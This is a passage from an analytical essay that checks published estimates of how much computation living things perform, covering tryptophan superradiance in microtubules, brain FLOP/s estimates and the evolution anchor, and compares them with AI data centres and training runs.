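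Dividing power by 0.1 to 1 electronvolt assumes that life performs 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, so the result can't be used as evidence that cells compute efficiently.

The words "with a biological function" also exclude an enormous number of events. Water molecules constantly break and remake hydrogen bonds with their neighbours. In a simulation of a protein in water, Xin (2026), in *Molecular Dynamics-Derived Coloured Noise Mediates Anderson Localisation and Environment-Assisted Transport*, found that this takes about 1.8 picoseconds (a picosecond is 10⁻¹² seconds). If living things contain 1.4 × 10¹⁸ grams of water, and each molecule changes one bond in that time:

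1.4 × 10¹⁸ g ÷ 18 g/mol × 6.02 × 10²³ ÷ (1.8 × 10⁻¹² s) ≈ 3 × 10⁵² changes per second

That one-second count exceeds the highest bio-op estimate for four billion years. The energy test doesn't exclude this count, because random heat breaks these bonds and the energy returns when they form again. Lloyd and Reilly exclude these changes by counting only bonds that take part in a biochemical process. But water helps proteins fold and enzymes work, so where the process stops is partly a matter of choice.

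### One person and the data centres

Lloyd and Reilly also estimate that the cells of one person perform 10²⁰ to 10²² bio-ops a second, about as many as the logical operations of all the world's computers. Their inputs are a metabolic rate of 100 watts, of which 1 to 10% goes directly into bio-ops, and an energy of 0.1 to 1 electronvolt for each. Those inputs give a lower answer:

1 W ÷ (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁸ per second

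10 W ÷ (1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ J) ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ per second

Both ends of the published range are about 16 times too high. At 0.1 electronvolts each, 10²² bio-ops a second would take 160 watts, more than the person's whole metabolism. Using all 100 watts would give 6 × 10²⁰ to 6 × 10²¹ bio-ops a second, which fits the published range, so the calculation may have left out the 1 to 10% factor.

In their estimate for all life, Lloyd and Reilly divide the entire captured power by the bond energy, without first reducing it to the share that goes into bio-ops. If that share is only 1 to 10% in humans, it is presumably similar in other organisms, and the total for all life should also fall by a factor of 10 to 100.

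The correction also affects their claim that the brain performs at most a few percent of the body's bio-ops. Their estimate for the brain, 10¹⁹ bio-ops a second, is 1.6% of the corrected upper figure for the body but exceeds the corrected lower figure.

To show how much less efficient machines are, Lloyd and Reilly write that data centres in the United States consume about half a terawatt, ten times as much as Americans consume in food. They cite Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, who estimated 176 terawatt-hours for 2023. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average power was:

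176 TWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 0.020 TW, or 20 gigawatts

Half a terawatt is 25 times the roughly 20 gigawatts that US data centres used on average in 2023. It is close to average US electricity use, since Shehabi and colleagues put the data centres' share at 4.4%. At 100 watts each, 340 million Americans use 34 gigawatts of food energy, so the data centres used about 40% less power than the people did.

That will probably change soon. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimated that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 22 gigawatts, and projected 649 terawatt-hours for 2030, or 74 gigawatts. Its highest projection for 2030 is 96 gigawatts, less than a fifth of half a terawatt.

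### Light shared between molecules

Kurian starts from a physical effect called superradiance. The amino acid tryptophan absorbs ultraviolet light and can fluoresce, releasing the energy as light of a longer wavelength. Each basic unit, or dimer, of the protein tubulin contains eight tryptophans. Dimers join to form microtubules, hollow fibres about 22 nanometres across that help cells keep their shape and move material. One turn of the fibre has 13 dimers and so 104 tryptophans.

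When tryptophans are close together, a single photon's energy can be spread over many of them in one quantum state. If n molecules share it equally and in phase, each contributes 1/√n of a single molecule's emission amplitude, so together they contribute n × 1/√n = √n. The emission rate is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the group emits its photon n times as fast as one molecule would, which is called superradiance. In other arrangements the contributions cancel and the energy stays in the group longer, which is called subradiance.

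Superradiance should leave a trace in the fluorescence quantum yield, the fraction of absorbed photons that the molecules emit again. If Γ is the rate at which they emit light and Γₙᵣ the rate at which they lose the energy in other ways, mostly as heat, then

yield = Γ ÷ (Γ + Γₙᵣ)

A higher Γ raises the yield, provided that the other losses stay the same.

### What the laboratory measurements show

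In *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (2023), Babcock, Montes-Cabrera, Kurian and colleagues measured the yield in tryptophan, tubulin and microtubules at room temperature.

| Sample | Yield with 280 nm light (%) | Yield with 295 nm light (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4 ± 1.1 | 11.4 ± 1.1 |
| Tubulin dimers | 10.6 ± 0.6 | 10.9 ± 1.3 |
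| Microtubules | 17.6 ± 2.1 | 14.7 ± 1.6 |

Assembling dimers into microtubules raised the yield by 66% at one wavelength and 35% at the other. Babcock and colleagues took this as evidence of superradiance. They also simulated larger structures containing more than 100,000 tryptophans, such as the bundles of microtubules in nerve fibres, but could not measure real ones because of scattered light and impure samples.

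The measured rise of 35 to 66% is much larger than superradiance should produce. Without disorder, the model used by Babcock and colleagues has states that emit hundreds or thousands of times faster than a single tryptophan. At body or room temperature, heat spreads the energy over many states, most of which don't emit unusually fast, and the predicted yield of a microtubule goes up by only about 5%. The model also predicted a higher yield in dimers than in free tryptophan, but the measured yield was lower. Babcock and colleagues argued that reduced heat loss was unlikely to explain the rise in microtubules, since the dimers had shown the opposite. But if superradiance adds only about 5%, something else has to account for most of the rise.

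Scattering may be part of the explanation, because microtubules scatter ultraviolet light as well as absorbing it, and measurements of transmitted light cannot easily separate the two. Gassab and Craddock (2026), in *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy*, repeated the comparison at the University of Waterloo and calculated each yield with and without a correction for scattering. At 280 nanometres, the yield rose by 6% without the correction and 47% with it. At 295 nanometres, where tryptophan accounts for almost all the absorption and the test is most direct, the change ranged from a fall of 59% to a rise of 13%. Their model predicted a rise of about 5%, so the uncertainty is many times larger than the predicted effect.

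Gassab and Craddock are open to the idea, and Craddock had worked with Kurian on the theory. They found better support in a second experiment, in which adding free tryptophan to microtubules lowered the yield by 7 to 16%, compared with the 2 to 9% their model had predicted. But they note that changes in a molecule's surroundings or reabsorption of the emitted light can alter yields without superradiance, and that nobody knows where the added tryptophan went. Measuring how quickly the light fades would distinguish faster emission from reduced heat loss.

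Disorder is the other difficulty, because superradiance depends on the molecules' contributions staying in phase. According to *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025), even partly randomising the directions of the tryptophans in a model microtubule destroys the effect. Real proteins are less disordered than that, but when Gassab and Craddock built microtubules from simulated snapshots of moving tubulin, the brightest states became much weaker.

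Xin examined how much the surrounding water and protein disturb the tryptophans' energies. The typical disturbance was 0.11 electronvolts, while the strongest coupling between two tryptophans in a dimer was 0.007 electronvolts. In the simulation, energy that started on one tryptophan mostly stayed on that molecule and its closest partner, which together still held 90% of it after three picoseconds. In the simpler model of noise that earlier researchers had used, the pair held 50%. Two molecules can emit light at most twice as fast as one. But Xin simulated only one dimer, and Babcock and colleagues argue that long-range coupling makes large networks more resistant to disorder than small ones. Superradiance in microtubules is therefore plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than the "experimental confirmation" Kurian describes.

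### From one fibre to all life

Kurian takes 10¹³ operations a second as the most that superradiant states in the fibres can perform, citing calculated lifetimes and fast laser measurements. He then scales up to all eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. They contain 465 billion tonnes of carbon, and he assumes a billionth of a gram of carbon and 100 fibres per cell:

4.65 × 10¹⁷ g ÷ 10⁻⁹ g per cell ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁶ cells

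4.7 × 10²⁶ cells × 100 fibres × 10¹³ per second ≈ 5 × 10⁴¹ operations per second

Kurian rounds this to 10⁴¹ and multiplies by the age of the Earth to get 10⁶⁰ operations over the planet's history. He points out that 10⁶⁰ is roughly the age of the universe divided by the Planck time, a tiny interval defined by fundamental physical constants. It is also about the square root of 10¹²⁰, the number of operations the observable universe could have performed. He proposes this as a conjecture linking life to cosmology.

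The multiplication does not reach 10⁶⁰. The Earth is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so even the unrounded rate gives only 7 × 10⁵⁸. The age of the universe divided by the Planck time is 8 × 10⁶⁰, more than 100 times as much. Kurian says he works to orders of magnitude and drops constant factors, but a coincidence between two numbers is much less striking when they differ by a factor of 100.

Several of the inputs are also generous. One passage applies the figure of 10¹³ to the whole bundle of fibres in a nerve cell, but the global estimate requires it to apply to each fibre. If it applies to the bundle, the total falls a hundredfold. About 97% of the carbon is in plants, much of it in wood, where most cells are dead and have no working microtubules. The figure of 100 fibres per cell has no derivation.

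Kurian's estimate also contains the mistake behind the figure of 1.6 × 10³⁹ for transcription. It multiplies the number of fibres by the top speed of one fibre, as though every fibre always worked at full speed.

### The power that the fibres would need

The photons that excite tryptophan carry about 4.4 electronvolts, or 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If each operation uses one excitation:

10⁴¹ × 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J ≈ 7 × 10²² watts

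That is about 400,000 times all the sunlight reaching Earth and 250 million times the power that life has for chemistry outside photosynthesis. Little sunlight of such a short wavelength gets through the ozone layer, so Kurian relies instead on the faint light that cells emit as a by-product of metabolism. Even if cells turned all their chemical energy into ultraviolet excitations, they could make only 4 × 10³² a second. That is fewer than 10,000 for each of the 4.7 × 10²⁸ fibres, compared with the assumed 10¹³.

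Kurian could reply that 10⁴¹ is a maximum rate, not a measured one. He calls it an upper bound and writes that life can have performed "no more than" 10⁶⁰ operations. As a limit, it does not conflict with the energy supply, because it describes what the fibres could do with unlimited power. But it then gives almost no information about how much computing life has done. Elsewhere in the same paper, he calls 10⁴¹ a "conservative estimate" of life's computational capacity, which invites readers to treat it as more than an upper limit.

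He could also reply that not all of an excitation's energy need be lost, because one fibre might absorb the photon that another emits. But in the measurements, even microtubules emitted fewer than one photon for every five they absorbed, so more than 80% of the energy would still be lost at each step if every emitted photon were recaptured.

A more promising version of the reply is that one excitation might support many operations before it ends. An excited tryptophan in water lasts about three nanoseconds, long enough for 30,000 steps at 10¹³ a second. The power required then drops to 2 × 10¹⁸ watts, still about 14 times the sunlight reaching Earth. Some subradiant states should emit light far more slowly, and they last much longer in models that leave out heat loss. In a real protein, an excitation that cannot be emitted as light still turns into heat after the usual few nanoseconds.

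Kurian's calculation for the brain has the same problem. He considers ultraviolet pulses of about a microwatt from each nerve cell, which would carry away errors as well as energy. For 10¹¹ nerve cells, this comes to as much as 10⁵ watts. A human brain uses about 20 watts, enough to power one part in 5,000 of this activity if it did nothing else. If the 10⁵ watts turned to heat, they would bring the brain to boiling point in about three seconds. Kurian calls the rate physically sustainable because it would take 30 years to use up 0.1% of the energy in the brain's mass, as given by E = mc². But brains get their energy from sugar and oxygen and cannot convert their mass into energy.

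Lloyd and Reilly noticed that their count for the history of life was far from Kurian's, but their description of his method doesn't match his published paper. They say he got his lower bound of about 10⁴⁰ operations by counting superradiant photons, and his upper bound of 10⁶⁰ by assuming that the whole mass-energy of living things goes to computation. In the published paper, the 10⁴⁰ comes from nerve cells firing about a thousand times a second, and the 10⁶⁰ comes from superradiant fibres. Kurian does use mass-energy, through E = mc², but he applies it to the universe rather than to life.

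The arithmetic supports the published paper. The 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things have a mass-energy of about 5 × 10³¹ joules. The Margolus–Levitin bound limits that much energy to 3 × 10⁶⁵ operations a second, or 4 × 10⁸² over the age of the Earth. So the gap of eight to ten orders of magnitude between the two histories comes from assuming that protein fibres run at full speed, which would take more power than life has, and not from mass-energy.

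### Whether the fibres compute anything

Even a fibre with enough power would not necessarily be computing. Kurian finds it significant that 10¹³ operations a second is within about a factor of 100 of the Margolus–Levitin limit for an ultraviolet photon. That limit is close to the frequency of the light, around 10¹⁵ oscillations a second. Any process that absorbs or emits light within 100 or so oscillations comes equally close to the limit, whether or not it processes usable information.

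Kurian also compares the tryptophans to qubits, the quantum computer's equivalent of bits, and notes that large fibres have far more than 100,000 of them. But superradiance as he describes it involves one photon at a time. A microtubule 800 nanometres long has 10,400 tryptophans, so a single excitation can be in any of 10,400 places, which can record at most log₂ 10,400 ≈ 13 bits. A quantum computer with 10,400 usable qubits would have 2¹⁰⁴⁰⁰ basic states. Such a computer also corrects its errors by repeatedly measuring groups of qubits while an ordinary processor works out what went wrong. Nobody has found a part of the cell that does this for microtubules.

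Press coverage gave readers little sense of these difficulties. *Cells Might Be Doing Quantum Computing* (Puiu, 2025) quoted four scientists besides Kurian, all favourable. One, Majed Chergui, was a co-author of the laboratory study. Another, Lloyd, welcomed the reminder that living things out-compute artificial systems. That same month, he and Reilly published a total at least eight orders of magnitude lower.

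In *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026) simulated how quantum correlations between tryptophans spread and fade in the same networks. When a dimer started in its most superradiant state, the correlations mostly vanished within about a nanosecond as the energy left as light, but when it started in its most subradiant state, they lasted through all 80 nanoseconds of the simulation. The fast-emitting states that Kurian's speed depends on are therefore the ones that lose information from the fibre soonest. Gassab and colleagues add that their model "does not assume that ultraviolet excitations directly implement neuronal computation".

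To show that a superradiant fibre computes, someone would have to identify an input that the cell controls, show that the fibre reliably turns it into a particular output, and find something in the cell that responds to that output. A higher yield alone would not be enough. Ribosomes meet all three conditions, but nobody has yet shown that superradiant fibres meet any of them. Kurian takes a broader view of computing, in which life and the universe mostly compute the motion of their own particles.

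### What widening the definition does

If every physical event counts as an operation, the total depends on how finely one divides the events. The estimates below all describe the same living world.

| What counts as an operation | Rate per second | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a pair of DNA letters (prokaryotes only) | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | Number of cells and how often they are replaced |
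| Absorbing a photon for photosynthesis | 8 × 10³³ | Light energy used, divided by energy per photon |
| Making or breaking a chemical bond | 10³³ to 10³⁵ | Captured power, divided by an assumed bond energy |
| Exciting a protein fibre | 10⁴¹ | Assumed number of fibres, multiplied by top speed |
| Rearranging a hydrogen bond in water | 3 × 10⁵² | Amount of water, multiplied by a simulated speed |
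| Any change that mass-energy permits | 3 × 10⁶⁵ | Margolus–Levitin bound applied to living carbon |

The counts rise further down the table because the definitions of computation widen, not because life computes any better. When a bacterium copies its DNA, it ends up with a usable copy, and a mistake in that copy can kill the daughter cell. Most changes to the hydrogen bonds in the cell's water have no effect a moment later. The wider definitions add mainly events like these hydrogen-bond changes, so a larger count is weaker evidence of useful computation.

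A fair comparison would apply the same definition to machines, which raises their counts too. An AI chip that draws 700 watts at about 0.7 volts carries a current of 1,000 amperes, which is 6 × 10²¹ electrons a second. Each electron gives up about 0.7 electronvolts, well within the range that Lloyd and Reilly use for a bio-op. If each electron counts as an operation, a single chip performs at least ten times as many as the corrected figure for a human body. Lloyd and Reilly conclude that one person outperforms all the data centres in the world because they count molecular events in the person but only logical operations in the machines.

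Because the energy per event is similar on both sides, dividing power by energy just ranks systems by how much power they use. A 700-watt chip therefore scores higher than a 100-watt person, and so would an electric kettle. Counting atomic movements has even less to do with computing. The atoms in a silicon chip vibrate about 10¹³ times a second even when the chip is switched off, so one gram of silicon goes through 2 × 10³⁵ vibrations a second, more than the highest bio-op estimate for all life on Earth.

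## Brains and the whole of evolution

Counting every molecular event as computation does not distinguish a computer from a kettle, so a useful comparison with AI needs a narrower class of events. Nerve signals are the obvious choice, because brains recognise faces, plan routes and produce sentences, and people build AI systems to do the same. Brains also account for very little of life's chemistry. Eight billion human brains at 20 watts each use 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts, about 0.06% of the 2.8 × 10¹⁴ watts that life has for chemistry outside photosynthesis. A total for the whole biosphere therefore gives almost no information about brains.

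Kempes and colleagues left thinking out of their counts. They reasoned that a proper count would have to include the "software" of human cognition as well as each neuron's inputs and outputs, and nobody fully understands that software. Other researchers have avoided this problem by counting signals or by estimating how large a computer would need to be to do a brain's work.

### The signals in one brain

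When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. It sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre that branches to many synapses. There the spike releases neurotransmitters, molecules that bind to the next neuron and push its voltage up or down. Lloyd and Reilly count these bindings:

10¹¹ neurons × 10 spikes a second × 10³ synapses × 10⁴ molecules = 10¹⁹ per second

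Without the molecules, the same inputs give 10¹⁵ synapse firings a second. Lloyd and Reilly's upper figure for firings, 10¹⁸, is far too high, because the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and each would have to fire at least 1,000 times a second. The most thorough review of such figures is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It cites the neuroscientist Peter Lennie's calculation that an average of just 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

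By that standard even ten spikes a second is too many. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1, which gives these counts:

| What counts as an operation | Rate per second | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron firing | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ neurons, 0.1 to 1 spike a second |
| A spike arriving at a synapse | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, same firing rate |
| A neurotransmitter molecule binding | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ | Previous row × 10⁴ molecules |

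Lloyd and Reilly's figure of 10¹⁹ remains at the top of the last row because they assumed few synapses per neuron, which offsets the high firing rate they also assumed.

### How large a computer would be enough

Carlsmith instead tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any task that a human brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

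The mechanistic method models the brain's signals. A spike arriving at a synapse changes the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection, and a computer can reproduce that change with one addition. At one FLOP per arrival, modeling the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Allowing up to 100 FLOPs per arrival, to cover complications such as the gradual opening and closing of membrane channels, raises the upper end to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

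The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. The simplest models add up incoming signals until they reach a threshold, which takes at most 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through the membrane, takes about 120 FLOPs per neuron per tenth of a millisecond, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. More detailed simulations need far more computation. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimates that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. But that figure is for simulating the chemistry, most of which may have no bearing on what the brain computes.

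The functional method starts from software that does part of the brain's job. An image classifier that processes ten pictures a second uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes that it does the work of 1% of the visual cortex, and that matching human vision would take a network 100 times larger. Since 1% of the visual cortex contains 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith admits that he largely made up the adjustments, and he gives the result little weight.

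For the limit method he divides the brain's power by the Landauer bound at body temperature:

20 W ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹ J) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second

This caps the FLOP/s needed only if one FLOP can replace whatever the brain does each time it erases a bit. No law of physics guarantees that, since a brain could in principle compute reversibly. Carlsmith finds the assumption plausible mainly because the brain's parts use so much energy. One of his advisers, Paul Christiano, was very confident that a brain would need at least ten ATP molecules to do as much computing as one FLOP. The brain uses 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second, so by Christiano's figure it does the equivalent of at most 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

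The last method estimates the brain's computation from its communication. In a standard test of searching a network, a supercomputer performs roughly 500 to 600 FLOPs for each link it follows. If a spike crossing a synapse counts as following a link, and brains have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication, the estimate for the brain is between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check this estimate in detail.

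Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. These figures estimate how much computation would be enough, and a more efficient program might need far less. For example, a person needs an enormous number of neural spikes to multiply two 32-bit numbers, which a computer can do in one FLOP. The figures also don't limit how fast machines can run. The Fugaku supercomputer already ran at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, above the whole range that Carlsmith found most plausible.

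### The energy in a nerve signal

If the brain's 20 watts are shared among the spikes arriving at synapses, each arrival takes

20 W ÷ 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J, up to 20 W ÷ 10¹³ = 2 × 10⁻¹² J

That is the energy of 250,000 to 25 million ATP molecules, whereas a ribosome uses four to add an amino acid. The division somewhat overstates the energy per signal, because perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to upkeep.

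A more direct estimate leads to a similar conclusion. Carlsmith cites 1998 work by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues, which estimated that synapses and nerve cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ kT per bit, or roughly 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the Landauer bound. A ribosome, by comparison, uses 26 times its equivalent minimum. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, the physicist Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computing is near the bound. Riedel gives the example of the nerve that makes a leg kick, which uses far more energy than the few bits in its signal require, partly because so large a system needs redundancy.

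### Cannell's argument that brains are efficient

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, thinks the Landauer bound is the wrong standard for judging a working computer. His summary appears in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), the announcement of a contest to test his claims. He holds that the brain is close to the best practical 10-watt computer, meaning that a designer could improve its size, speed, heat or energy use only by making one of the others worse. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that brains are about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. If Cannell is right, an AI that matches the brain on ordinary hardware has little efficiency left to gain.

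Cannell notes that a switch using only the Landauer energy, about 0.02 electronvolts, gives the wrong result almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong about 1% of the time, and he takes about 1 electronvolt as the energy needed for reliable switching. He then argues that a synapse does much more than a switch, because it stores the strength of a connection, multiplies an incoming signal by it and adjusts that strength as the animal learns. He estimates that such an analog device needs at least about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit multiplication. Moving signals along the brain's wiring, he estimates, needs perhaps another watt.

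With 10¹⁴ synapse firings a second, the multiplications come to

10¹⁴ × 6,000 × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J ≈ 0.1 watts

Adding the wiring gives about 1.1 watts, so a 10-watt brain would be within a factor of ten of the minimum. The same circuit running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts, which would produce more heat than any skull could get rid of.

Yudkowsky objected that each spike releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and lets thousands of ions through the membrane, and the cell has to pump them all back. He could not see how a process with so many irreversible steps could be close to a limit. Cannell answered that an accurate analog multiplication needs many particles, because random variation in a small number would swamp the signal. His answer explains why an analog synapse uses thousands of molecules, but not why a computer would have to be analog.

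In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a contributor called DaemonicSigil calculates that multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally takes a minimum of less than 0.32 electronvolts, the energy needed to erase the 16 input bits. That figure is too low because it ignores the intermediate steps. Carlsmith cites a count of 512 erasures for an 8-bit multiplication in existing designs, which would take about 10 electronvolts at the Landauer bound and about 500 at Cannell's figure of 1 electronvolt per erasure. Even 500 electronvolts is less than a tenth of 6,000 electronvolts, though it leaves out the wires inside the multiplier.

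DaemonicSigil also disputes the figure of 1 electronvolt. A bit needs that much energy to hold its value securely, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Cannell replied that conventional computers and brains don't recover it, and that he had meant his limit to apply only to conventional, irreversible machines. He agreed that reversible or quantum computers could eventually do better, and that he should state the restriction more carefully.

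Wiring makes up most of the 1.1 watts, and it draws the strongest objections. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each of which uses energy to copy a bit from its neighbour. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, rejects this model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A voltage change at one end of a short wire on a chip reaches the whole wire almost at once, so the wire never holds a row of separate bits to copy.

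Byrnes has another explanation for the losses in real chips, which is that the wires run at the same voltage as the transistors. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to stand out from the noise in the wire. Because the energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, a 500-millivolt signal loses about (500 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 500,000 times as much energy as a 0.7-millivolt signal would. Tiny voltage converters or switches that work at lower voltages could remove most of that loss. Byrnes knows of laboratory prototypes for some of these ideas but doubts that they will reach commercial chips soon.

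One contestant tested the tile model on a real cable. According to the manufacturer's figures, a 100-metre coaxial cable carrying 1 watt at 5 gigahertz loses 0.906 watts as heat, and in theory it could carry 160 billion bits a second:

0.906 W ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits/s × 10⁵ mm) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre

Cannell's supposed minimum was about 10⁻¹⁴, nearly 200 times higher. The cable is much thicker than a nerve fibre, so the example fits his broader view that designers trade space for energy. But it shows that the tile model doesn't hold for all wires.

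The organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, gave prizes to four of Cannell's critics for the quality of their arguments, without ruling on who was right. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he writes that he once gave a talk supporting Cannell's view but had become much more sceptical, and that the tile model seemed "likely invalid". He still thought many of the points about design trade-offs were sensible. The remaining argument applies only to one kind of engineering, and it may well be true that a soft, warm, 10-watt machine built from cells could not do much better than the brain.

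Machines do not have to be any of those things. In the discussion under the contest announcement, Byrnes pointed out that the electricity for an AI server using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less per hour than the minimum wage. Cannell largely agreed, but noted that all the world's electricity could run only about 250 million such servers at 20 kilowatts each. So energy efficiency affects how many machines people can run, and matters a great deal for battery-powered robots, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a machine more capable than a brain.

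### All the neurons on Earth

Kurian gives a figure for all animals together as a baseline for his much larger estimate for protein fibres. He starts from 2 billion tonnes of carbon in animals, assumes that brains make up 1% of their mass, and allows a billionth of a gram of carbon per neuron:

2 × 10¹⁵ g × 0.01 ÷ 10⁻⁹ g = 2 × 10²² neurons

2 × 10²² neurons × 10³ operations a second = 2 × 10²⁵ per second

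He rounds this to 10²⁵. The mass per neuron is about right for humans, who have 10¹¹ neurons in a 1.5-kilogram brain, but it is probably much too high for insects. By this count, humans have about 4% of all the neurons on Earth.

The weak input is the rate. A thousand operations a second is close to the fastest that a neuron can fire, and Carlsmith puts the energy in a typical spike in the cortex at 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT. Using the lower value:

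2 × 10²⁵ × 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ J ≈ 9 × 10¹⁴ watts

All the organisms that live on other organisms' photosynthesis, including fungi and most bacteria, share only 1.1 × 10¹⁴ watts. Spikes presumably take less energy in small animals with short nerve fibres, but they would have to take at most an eighth as much even if animals had all of that power to themselves and used it only for spikes. At Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, Kurian's neurons would fire 2 × 10²¹ to 2 × 10²² times a second. That would take at most 9 × 10¹² watts even at the higher energy per spike, which is less than the total available.

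### The computing that evolution used

AI forecasters use a similar total to estimate how much computing it might take to produce intelligence. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, examines the reasoning. The argument goes that evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error. Engineers could run a similar search on computers and guide it with foresight, so they should need no more searching than evolution did.

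Shulman and Bostrom also explain why evolution's record on Earth could greatly understate the search that an engineer should expect. Anyone who studies that record must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if it took extraordinary luck and failed nearly everywhere else. One way to test for luck is to look for abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses and crows both solve difficult problems, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. This suggests that many of the steps toward intelligence were not flukes, but it can't show whether the last steps to human intelligence were, because those happened only once.

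In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, turned the idea into a number, which she called the evolution anchor. She wanted the total computing done by the nervous systems of our ancestors and the animals living alongside them. Since small animals vastly outnumber large ones, she took the typical ancestor to be like a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons. She assumed 10²¹ of them at any time, each performing the equivalent of 10⁴ FLOP/s, for about a billion years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds:

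10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

A billion years is nearer 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so the unrounded product is 3 × 10⁴¹.

Cotra's rate for all these animals, 10²⁵ FLOP/s, happens to match Kurian's figure, but Kurian multiplied the number of neurons by their top firing rate. Cotra's FLOPs are closer to spikes arriving at synapses, which take far less energy than whole spikes. At the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹² joules per arrival calculated for the human brain, her rate would need between 2 × 10¹¹ and 2 × 10¹³ watts. Consumers have enough energy for that, although at the upper end their nervous systems would use nearly a fifth of it.

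The estimate of 10⁴¹ operations may be too low for repeating evolution, because it leaves out the bodies and surroundings that a simulation would also have to include. It may also be far more than intelligence requires, because evolution selected the worms in the estimate for surviving and reproducing, and most of their nerve signals went into moving and feeding. Cotra gave the estimate only about a tenth of the weight in her forecast.

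Lloyd and Reilly make a similar but looser comparison between the 10⁵⁰ bio-ops in the history of life and the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits of text used to train large language models. They suggest that it may be too soon to expect AI to match the sophistication of natural intelligence. But they are comparing chemical events, most of them in microbes and plants, with data. Evolution's data had to pass through genomes, and a human genome of about 3 billion pairs of letters holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, far less than the training text.

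Comparing operations with operations means estimating the size of a training run, which developers rarely publish. Recent AI hardware performs about 10¹² FLOPs per joule at full speed, including the power for cooling. If a run in 2026 occupied a one-gigawatt data centre for 100 days (8.6 × 10⁶ seconds) and used 40% of the hardware's capacity, it would perform

10⁹ W × 8.6 × 10⁶ s × 10¹² FLOP/J × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

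This is a rough figure for the largest runs of the year, and it could be several times too high or too low. The evolution anchor is about 30 trillion times larger. At the same 10¹² FLOPs per joule, reaching 10⁴¹ FLOPs would take 10²⁹ joules, as much energy as all the sunlight that falls on Earth in nearly 19,000 years.

That would be discouraging if AI had to repeat evolution, but the anchor is an upper estimate of the computation needed to produce intelligence. If a search like evolution's is enough, and Earth was not unusually lucky, nobody should need much more than 10⁴¹ FLOP. The calculation does not limit how much computation machines can perform. Better methods can reduce the amount needed without any change in hardware, and AI systems already write software and prove theorems after training runs that used a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

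The opposite mistake is to assume that machines need only match a small biological figure. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. The 2026 run is some 3,000 times larger, so by this measure machines have already used far more computation to learn than any person does. But a child begins with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and neither the 10²⁴ FLOP nor the size of the training run includes the computation that evolution required.

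## Putting computers on the same scale

A training run uses only some of the world's chips. A comparison with the whole biosphere needs a total for all of them:

chips in use × FLOP/s per chip × bit operations per FLOP = bit operations per second

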